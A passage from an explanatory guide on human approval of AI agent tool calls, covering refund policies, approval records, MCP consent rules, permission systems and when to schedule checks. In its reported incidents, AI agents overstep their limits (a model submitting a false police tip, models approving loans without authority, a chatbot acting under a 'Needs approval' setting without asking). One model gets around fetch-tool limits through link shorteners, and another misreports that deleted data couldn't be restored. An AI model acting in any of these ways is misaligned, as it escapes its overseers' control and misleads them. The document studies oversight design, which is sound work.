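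If a customer writes "Stop, wrong order", adding the message to the conversation therefore won't stop the payment unless the status of rq-71 also changes. In Letta, an agent with a pending request accepts no other messages, so the shop's own application would have to recognise the objection and submit it as a refusal.

The person who decides must have the authority to decide. In the Letta and Mistral examples, the decision message identifies the call but not the person who decided, so the shop's software has to establish who that was before it sends the message. A customer can confirm that they want €250 back, but can't authorise the shop to pay it. An employee with a €100 limit can't approve the refund either, and if a reviewer raises the amount, the software has to check the reviewer's limit against the new amount. For irreversible actions, the UT Austin slides suggest two approvers.

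### The approval record

An approval record should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent proposed, who approved it and what happened. For the refund, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "key": "rq-71",
  "proposed": "issue_refund(A-102, 250)",
  "order_when_shown": {"paid": 250, "refunded": 0},
  "decision": "approved",
  "decided_by": "employee 14",
  "decided_at": "2026-12-04T14:30:00+01:00",
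  "executed": "issue_refund(A-102, 250)",
  "order_before_payment": {"paid": 250, "refunded": 0},
  "refund_number": "RF-2209",
  "order_afterwards": {"paid": 250, "refunded": 250}
}
```

A full record would also include the digest, the approval's expiry time and any reason for a refusal. The proposed and executed calls have separate fields because a reviewer may have edited the call before it ran. With the order's state at each stage, the shop can later tell whether the employee overlooked an earlier refund or the refund was issued after they looked.

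The last field has to come from the order database because the agent's own report may be wrong. After Replit's agent deleted a production database, it said the data couldn't be restored, but according to UT Austin, the restore worked.

Deng, Lu and colleagues use such records to locate faults by finding the first point where events depart from the decision. If the model never made the approved call, the shop should examine the input the model received. If the model made the call but the software never sent it, the framework lost it. If a refused call changed the database, some part of the workflow failed to enforce the refusal.

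### What the Model Context Protocol requires

A shop that connects to a payment company's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't rely on the protocol to guarantee human approval of tool calls. The MCP overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and under the specification such words are binding only in capitals. The specification also says that the protocol can't enforce consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends human confirmation with a capitalised "SHOULD".

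The rules are stricter for elicitation, the protocol's name for questions that a server puts to the user.

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming tool calls | Nothing | Let a person deny any call, ask before sensitive ones, show the arguments, and keep a log |
| Questions from a server | The host shows which server is asking, offers ways to decline and cancel, and lets the user change form answers before sending them | The host makes clear what the server wants to know and why |
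| Passwords and payment credentials | The server sends the user to a web page instead of using a form, and the host shows the address and gets consent before opening it | Use an encrypted web address |
| State that the host returns with the answer | The server protects it from tampering if it affects what the user may do, and enforces single use where that matters | Tie it to the user and the original call, and let it expire |

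The second and third rows come from Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). The last is about the saved state that a server can give the host while the user decides, instead of storing it. Binding that state to the original arguments is recommended but not required, so the shop should ask whether the payment company does it. Caldeira's demonstration binds the state this way and rejects the answer if the arguments have changed.

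In *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (February 2026), Ou criticised the protocol for having no standard message for requesting approval, which leaves every application to build its own system. The July revision didn't add one. A server can use elicitation to ask for confirmation, but hosts don't have to support it, and a server must not send a question to a host that doesn't. Körbächer advises servers to refuse a destructive action in that case. The protocol doesn't limit how often a server can ask, so Caldeira recommends that the host set a limit for each call.

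The user's response to such a question is accept, decline or cancel. Cancel means that the user closed the window without choosing, or that the page failed to load. The payment company's server shouldn't pay after a decline or a cancel, though it could reasonably ask again after a cancel. When the server sends the user to a web page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check whether they then confirmed the refund.

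## Choosing which tool calls need approval

So far, the shop has held every refund for an employee to review. At half a minute each, reviewing 5,000 refunds a month takes about 42 hours, most of it spent on small refunds with nothing wrong. A permission policy can let those run without review and hold the others.

### What makes a call worth holding

The operator should consider whether the action can be undone, how much damage it can do, who receives the data, and whether the user asked for it.

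The shop can delete an email draft but can't unsend an email. How reversible a call is depends partly on how the operator builds the tool. If `issue_refund` schedules the payment for midnight, an employee can cancel a wrong refund all afternoon, so it's less important to approve the call before it runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that agents take tentative actions before anyone approves them, with a way to roll back the changes if a person later denies permission. This suits changes to the shop's own database better than payments or messages, which other people may already have received.

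The possible damage from a refund depends mainly on its amount, which software can limit. *Janus* (2026) describes a test in which a model deciding on loans kept to its limit when its instructions stated the limit. When they didn't, it approved six loans without authority, three of them without any prompt injection. A gate with fixed rules blocked all six, but the gate relied on the amount that the model declared. In a further test, where a stand-in approved everything, the gate allowed payment of seven loans whose declared amounts were lower than the amounts requested. A gate should therefore take its figures from the database or from the call that will run.

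The recipient can matter more than the content. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different system with the same name, gives the example of an unknown sender who emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative, and often only the user can tell. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a Guardian report from September that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to the house.

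An otherwise harmless call can also be one the user never asked for, like the extra reads of private data that OverAct measured. Software can't easily tell from a conversation what the user asked for, but it can check whether the customer picked order A-101 from a menu. A policy therefore works better if the application records such choices.

### A policy for the refund agent

A shop can set the amount above which a refund needs approval using the same kind of calculation as for deciding whether to ask a question. Suppose one refund in 50 is wrong, a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and the shop loses half the money on any that get through. Reviewing a refund of *a* euros saves 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 × *a* = *a*/200 euros on average. If a review takes half a minute of an employee's time and costs €0.25, it saves more than it costs for refunds above €50. If only one refund in 200 were wrong,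 the limit would rise to €200.

With a limit of €50, the policy could look like this:

```
issue_refund
    forbid              if the order belongs to another customer
    forbid              if amount > paid - already refunded
    customer confirms   if the customer did not pick this order from a menu
    employee approves   if amount + this customer's other refunds today > 50

send_email
    employee approves   if the address is not the one on the customer's account
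    employee approves   if the text is not one of the shop's templates

find_orders
    forbid              if the search covers other customers' orders

any other tool, or any fact the software can't look up
    employee approves
```

A call to one of the three named tools runs immediately if none of that tool's lines applies. If several lines apply, the call needs every approval they list, but "forbid" overrides them all.

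| Proposed call | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| `issue_refund(A-101, 40)`, picked from the menu | Runs it |
| The same call, after a €15 refund earlier that day | Asks an employee, because the total is €55 |
| `issue_refund(A-102, 250)`, after "refund my last order" | Asks the customer about the order and an employee about the amount |
| `issue_refund(A-102, 400)` | Refuses it, because the customer paid €250 |
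| A standard confirmation to the address on the account | Runs it |
| The same email to an address from an order note | Asks an employee |

Without the daily total, five refunds of €50 would pay out €250 with no review. If an employee reviews 1,000 of the month's 5,000 refunds, the reviews take about 8 hours instead of 42. The last rule covers tools that the operator hasn't thought about, including any that a connected server adds later.

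### Why one rule per tool is too coarse

A single rule for `issue_refund` treats the €40 and €250 refunds the same way. With "allow", the agent pays both without review. Using "ask" brings back the 42 hours, and with "never" the agent can't issue refunds at all. The labels that Model Context Protocol servers attach to their tools, such as `destructiveHint`, have the same limitation because they describe a tool rather than a particular call.

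Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a more convenient version of this approach. A model read each tool's name, description and schema and sorted the tool by what it could do, such as spend, send or delete. Users could then write one rule for every tool that spends money, whichever company supplied it. The model never saw a call's arguments, so a rule about spending would still treat all refunds alike.

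The sorting also made mistakes. Yan compared it with labels that three people had given to 120 tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. If a user had forbidden one kind of action, the software would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7%. When the model sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels across runs. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

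### Rules that users write themselves

Yan also tested whether standing rules protect people better than case-by-case decisions. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were extra, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group allowed or denied every action individually. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all 7 extra ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

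| | Decided on every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest extra actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Some of the people most inclined to refuse had already chosen "never", so the remaining requests may have gone to more permissive people. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that rules settled automatically, 60% of the extra actions ran in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action themselves. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already done the checking, much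 as people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty replies.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. When asked, at least 84% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan later added people only to the group that wrote rules. That group's difference from the group that decided on every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the group with a model reviewer did not.

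A rule such as "ask above €50" lets the agent issue most refunds without asking, while "ask before spending money" requires approval for every refund. Yan's participants couldn't set an amount, so the experiment doesn't show whether more precise rules would have protected them better.

### How 21 permission systems handle rules

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users, not only operators, influence what an agent may do. They describe each system by how the user specifies a policy, how software derives an internal rule from it, and how the system enforces that rule.

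| Step | Main approaches | For the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Choose from fixed options, write a sentence, label data as public or private, or write structured rules or code | "Ask me about refunds over €50" |
| Derive | Use the rule as written, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or have a model predict a rule from the user's request | `amount > 50 → ask` |
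| Enforce | Check calls with ordinary code, have a model judge them, run code that a model wrote, or leave each decision to the user | Code compares 250 with 50 and holds the call |

The data labels belong to information flow control, a method that tracks data as it moves from one tool to the next. It addresses another weakness of rules about single tools. Reading an order note may be fine, and so may emailing a customer, but emailing one customer's note to somebody else is not. If the note is labelled "private", code can block the email because its text came from that note.

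Twelve of the systems keep the user's effort low, 11 express policies as exact rules in a formal language, and 12 enforce them deterministically, so that the same call always gets the same decision. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system does all three. These aims are hard to combine because users have to learn a formal language to write formal rules. Plain sentences are easier to write, but a model then has to translate them, and it might turn "ask me about large refunds" into a limit of €500. Asking the user about every call avoids translation but interrupts them constantly.

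Michael and Roesner name two systems that come closest to combining all three. PRUDENTIA relies on the user to make decisions as the agent works. AC4A accepts plain language, but it lacks a concrete formal system and leaves enforcement to functions supplied with each tool, which may themselves use a model. However, the survey's lists place a third system, FORGE, in all three groups, and Michael and Roesner don't explain why it falls short. This may be because a model translates FORGE's plain-language policies, so its code could enforce a mistranslated rule. They consider the combination technically achievable.

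None of the 21 systems has formally verified enforcement code, meaning code mathematically proven to apply its rules correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then requested the same tasks under each available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether the access had ended.

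| Agent | Control offered to the user | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to chosen folders | The app had no way to revoke access, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
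| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, though chat mode needed permission |
| Codex | Approval requests or an automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot made a reasonable choice by the criteria above, since the user had asked for the draft and could delete it. But the "Needs approval" setting implied that it would ask first, and the browser log showed that the call was tagged `approvalRequired: false`. The user could prevent unapproved calls only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool. A user who selects "Needs approval" for a riskier action cannot know when Claude will skip the approval request.

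Michael and Roesner reproduced this result at least three times across June and July, using Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, and told Anthropic about it on 2 July. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, and the settings may have changed too. A user can repeat the test in a few minutes by requiring approval for a harmless action, telling the agent to do it, and seeing whether the agent asks first.

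These products mostly offered either frequent approval requests or an automated reviewer that users could barely control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a separate review, covering 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins, that describes the same dilemma.

### Predicting what the user would allow

A permission system could also learn from past decisions and ask only about unfamiliar cases. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's choices are regular enough for this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They had 205 people train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects.

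Participants' choices depended on the situation, the kind of data, and how much they cared about privacy. Each person tended to make similar choices in similar situations, and often agreed with other participants. People also made mistakes, often giving the assistant more access than it needed or too little.

The predictor puts the user's earlier decisions into a language model's prompt as examples, so the model can make predictions about kinds of data that have never come up before. It also uses collaborative filtering, a technique familiar from product recommendations, which finds people who have made similar decisions and uses their choices.

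With no history for a user, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. At that accuracy, an assistant that made 20 decisions a day would contradict its user about three times. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor decided only its most confident cases, so the system works better if the user decides the rest.

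Wu and colleagues predicted what people said they would share in imagined situations, which may differ from what people do with their own data. The researchers also left out actions such as payments, which they consider a separate problem. The results therefore don't support using a predictor to approve refunds.

Applying one approval to new cases is risky because a single decision can fit many rules. Suppose an employee approves a €250 refund on A-102 because the parcel arrived smashed. A system could infer that this employee approves refunds up to €250, refunds to this customer, or refunds for damaged goods. If it infers the first rule, it will pay the next €240 claim whatever the reason. Two of the 21 systems in the survey adjust their policies after each decision without giving users a way to prevent or reverse the change. A safer system would show the employee the proposed rule before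 using it, and would reuse an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments.

Revoking a permission can also have less effect than the user expects. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user describe a permission in plain language and check the formal version that a model drafts. But permissions can overlap, and removing one doesn't end access that another still covers. If the shop allowed refunds up to €50 for everyone and up to €100 for regular customers, regular customers could still get small refunds after the first permission was deleted.

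Brigham and colleagues built their version of Janus to compare such designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the requests. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. No design was best everywhere. Some of the simulated users tired of approving requests, but the experiment can't show how quickly real people do.

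### A false tip that nobody noticed

Checking the logs after tool calls have run is too late to prevent an unwanted call, as an incident in 2026 shows. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

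Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been in the website's records for 81 days by then. A form that a website accepts looks like a success in a log, so a search for errors won't find it. To catch the mistake, someone has to know that the agent shouldn't have sent the form.

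The criteria for approval would have flagged this call before it ran, because it sent false information to the police, couldn't be undone, and nobody had asked the model to report anything about a murder. A single rule for the whole browser would have been too coarse, because opening the page was harmless and only submitting the form needed approval.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal impact by its account, including some in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A gate that checks only the address written in a call can miss this, so it also has to check where the address leads. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*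 (2026). For an agent that makes up its own tasks, cutting off access is more practical than having a person review every form.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

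The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so providers have to decide which calls to hold for approval. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review says these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated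 products such as medical devices and machinery.

An agent that only handles refunds falls outside these categories. If the shop also used it to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment, and Article 14 would then apply from December 2027.

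## Where to place checks in a long task

A permission policy applies to one call at a time, but some jobs take dozens of calls that depend on each other. Suppose a supplier recalls a faulty lamp. The shop has its agent find every order that includes the lamp, work out what each customer paid for it, issue the refunds and email the customers. If the agent starts with the wrong product number, everything after that will be wrong, even though each refund looks fine by itself.

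An employee could review the plan before the agent makes any tool calls, or check its work at every step, at intervals, or once at the end. Earlier checks leave less work to redo, but they let the employee see less of what the agent will actually do.

### Agreeing on a plan first

In co-planning, the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files.

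1. The user describes the task. If the description is unclear, the agent asks a question.
2. The agent writes a plan, which is a list of steps in ordinary language.
3. The user edits the steps directly, requests changes in the chat, or has the agent write a new plan.
4. The agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan.
5. If the plan stops working along the way, the agent writes a new one, which the user also has to approve.

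For the recall, the plan might include the step "refund each order that contains the lamp". An employee would probably notice that this would also refund everything else in those orders. Correcting the step takes a few seconds, while recovering the money could take weeks.

Mozannar and colleagues hoped that co-planning would expose misunderstandings like this one and let users contribute what they know. In their example, an agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's shop officially sells it. The researchers also expected that people who had agreed to a plan could watch the agent less closely.

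In their main test, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a simulated user with a human-written solution plan could comment on the agent's plan and help it later. This doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing plans, because the simulated user also helped in other ways. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of all tasks, when the agent had none.

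Twelve people who tried the system often edited plans, mostly to add their own preferences. Several thought the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three complained that it ignored their changes.

### Convincing plans with mistakes in them

People can correct a plan only if they notice what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action before and after it ran, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the agent ended up with the right result on three of the tasks.

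| Task | What the agent got wrong | No involvement | Edited the plan | Corrected actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step, so the agent skipped one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | The plan was good, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm | Usually nothing | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
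| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing faulty plans helped, as did correcting faulty execution, but most people still didn't fix the problem. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, people who could edit it made it worse. The benefits and the damage roughly cancelled out, and the overall differences in success weren't significant.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never worked. The researchers think it looked right because it was clearly laid out and covered most of the request. The study's overall trust scores are harder to interpret because they count trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan was imperfect, but it produced the right result 78% of the time when it ran automatically,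 so people had some reason to trust it.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of today's agents. People may be just as easily convinced by a well-written plan now, and newer models write better ones.

Even with a high-quality plan, the agent failed about a third of the time, and in almost half of those failures it used the right tools but put a wrong value in at least one call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a call's arguments. In the recall, an employee could approve "refund the price of the lamp" without seeing that the agent is about to pay €400 instead of €40.

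### Plans that the agent doesn't follow

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write. Six skimmed the plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or inspect the code later. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

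The researchers built a review tool that lists the agent's assumptions and decisions, lets developers comment on each one, and attaches a test or a human check to each phase of the work. Each of sixteen developers then planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with this tool and one with the plan mode in Claude Code or Codex. Agents implemented all 32 accepted plans without further human help.

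| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Time for the agent to implement the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they didn't do significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The agents also followed more of the developers' requests, but that may not be due to the review itself, because Waypoint also instructs the implementing agent to check each criterion and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the built-in mode were for testing, a final check or delivery in small increments,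 and such an instruction would prevent that kind of omission.

It is unclear whether plan review produced better software. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, but so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were too narrow to settle the question, since one implementation passed them all despite omitting the planned web and mobile changes.

A poor plan can also be worse than none. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which agents did worse with poor plans than with no plan, and often departed from the plans they were given. They also cite a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of an agent's plans. An employee who has approved the recall plan therefore still needs to check the work itself.

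### A model of the time that checks take

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to schedule those later checks. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end, because they had to search the whole record for the mistake. But one participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, however, 30.8% of the practitioners who responded said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

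The eight people mostly dealt with errors in the same sequence. They checked the result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

The model calculates how long this takes for a task of N steps. For step m, p(m) is the probability that the agent gets it right, provided all the earlier steps were right. Once a step is wrong, the model treats everything after it as wrong until someone intervenes. There are three time costs:

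- c(j) is the time a person takes to confirm the result after step j.
- d(m) is the time to inspect step m while looking for the error.
- r(m) is the time the agent takes to redo step m.

Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. T(i, j) is the expected time from step i to the end of the task, and V(i) is that time when j is chosen to minimize it.

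```
V(N)    = 0
V(i)    = smallest T(i, j), for j = i+1, ..., N

T(i, j) = c(j)
        + P · V(j)
        + sum over m = i+1, ..., j of
          Q(m) · { d(i+1) + ... + d(m)  +  r(m) + ... + r(j)  +  V(m-1) }

P       = p(i+1) · ... · p(j)                  all steps are right
Q(m)    = p(i+1) · ... · p(m-1) · (1 - p(m))   step m is the first wrong one
```

Confirmation always takes the person c(j). The work is right with probability P, and then only the time after step j remains. Otherwise, the person inspects each step up to the first wrong one, m, and the agent redoes everything from m to j. Because the redone steps can fail too, the calculation continues from the last correct step, m − 1.

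Zhou and colleagues leave out the time a person takes to write a correction, because someone has to correct every error under any schedule. Their formula also leaves out the time the agent takes to first attempt each step, which is the same under every schedule.

A search finds the best schedule by working backwards. It starts with the last step, where there must be a check, and calculates V(N − 1). It then moves back one step at a time, tries every position for the next check, and keeps the quickest. The later values are already known, so it doesn't have to try complete schedules. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the search tries only 136 pairs of a starting point and a next check.

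### One check or two

In a two-step version of the recall, the agent first lists the affected orders and then issues the refunds. In this example, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and every duration is 1 unit.

The backward search starts with V(1), the time left once an employee has verified the list. The employee confirms the refunds in 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that they are wrong, in which case the employee spends 1 unit on diagnosis, the agent spends 1 on redoing them, and the situation is the same as before:

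V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75

If the employee checks after both steps, the total time A follows in the same way. An 80% chance of a correct list leads to the 1.75 units just calculated, and a 20% chance of a wrong one leads back to the start:

A = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + A), so A = 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5

With a single check at the end, both steps are right 64% of the time, and the employee is finished after 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that the list was wrong. The employee finds this after inspecting one step, but the agent has to redo both. There is also a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the refunds were wrong, which takes two inspections and one redo. The total time B is therefore:

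B = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + B) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so B = 2.36 / 0.8 = 2.95

The single check is quicker. If each step succeeds only half the time, V(1) rises to 4 and the order reverses:

A = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + A), so A = 4 / 0.5 = 8.0

B = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + B) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so B = 4.25 / 0.5 = 8.5

With these times, the two schedules take equally long at a success rate of about 62% per step. Slower confirmation favours the single final check. If confirming takes 2 units instead of 1, the final check is faster even at a 50% success rate, taking 11.5 units while the other schedule takes 12. Confirmation could easily be this slow in practice, because an employee who has turned to other work may take much longer to come back to the task than to read the result.

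On longer tasks, the best schedule usually falls between checking after every step and checking only at the end. For a 16-step image-editing task, the search puts a check after nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end if it gets each step right 99% of the time. If some steps are less reliable than others, the checks cluster around those steps.

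*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a simple approximation for a related case, in which a program does the checking and, if it finds an error, the agent redoes every step since the last check. The best interval between checks is about the square root of the product of the effort per check, measured in steps, and the average number of steps between errors. If a check takes as much effort as four steps and there is one error per hundred steps, the best interval is about √(4 × 100) = 20 steps. This holds only if part of the effort is the same for every check. If the effort is proportional to the amount of work checked, combining several steps into one check doesn't reduce the total effort, and it is best to check each step.

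### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent on online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the schedules were based on assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. At those rates, the agent would complete about a third of the tasks of each kind without an error. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with only a final check, and the error came at the same point both times.

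The model's checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for Overcooked. People spent more time on confirmation overall, but less on diagnosis and on waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to think about. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the final check.

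Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the agent made an error early and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. In the recall, the list of affected orders is therefore a good place for a check, since all the later work depends on it.

The 13.54% probably overstates the average benefit, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers report, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and extra checks on those would only take up time. A more reliable agent would make errors on even fewer tasks.

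Nobody in the experiment checked every step, so the evidence on checking that often comes from simulations. Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedules with randomly placed checks, ranging from about one per task to one at every step. Schedules with very few or very many checks were slow, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one in all three domains. But the simulations used the model's own assumptions, so they show only that the search finds good schedules if those assumptions are true.

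### Errors that people don't notice

One of those assumptions is that a check always reveals any error present. This wasn't true even of the eight people Zhou and colleagues watched at the outset, who missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In some cases it wasn't clear what counted as an error, such as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise three Magentic-UI tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. Being able to review the plan, watch the agent, approve actions and inspect the final answer did not prevent these errors.

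The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants in He and colleagues' study had similarly trusted well-organised plans.

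Obvious failures are easier to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed the checks, but they often missed defects that passed them and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A mistaken refund that the payment system accepts is more like the defects that passed the checks, because nothing on the screen fails.

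If a check can miss errors, the model underestimates how many mistakes remain at the end of a task. It also assumes that the agent never notices and repairs its own mistakes, which makes early checks look more useful than they are. Finally, it assumes that a corrected step is no more likely to succeed on the second attempt than on the first, although Zhou and colleagues allow for updating the probabilities during a task.

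### Steps that nobody can redo

For an agent with write calls, the most serious problem is the model's assumption that the agent can fix every error by redoing steps. In the experiment, putting a wrong item in a shopping cart only wasted time, including 20 seconds for each step the agent had to redo. If the agent refunds the wrong customers, redoing the step pays the right ones but doesn't recover the money or undo the first emails.

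In the two-step example, let one unit be a minute, and suppose somebody needs 20 minutes to sort things out each time the refund step goes wrong. At 80% success per step, the agent gets the list wrong an average of 0.25 times (0.2 / 0.8) before getting it right, and gets the refunds wrong another 0.25 times. If the only check comes at the end, both kinds of error lead to wrong payments. A check after each step stops the refunds from running on a wrong list, but it can't stop refunds that are themselves wrong.

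| When the employee checks | Checking and redoing | Wrong payments | Total, at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the refunds | 2.95 minutes | 0.50 | 12.95 minutes |
| After the list and after the refunds | 3.50 minutes | 0.25 | 8.50 minutes |
| Once, just before the refunds run | 2.95 minutes | 0 | 2.95 minutes |

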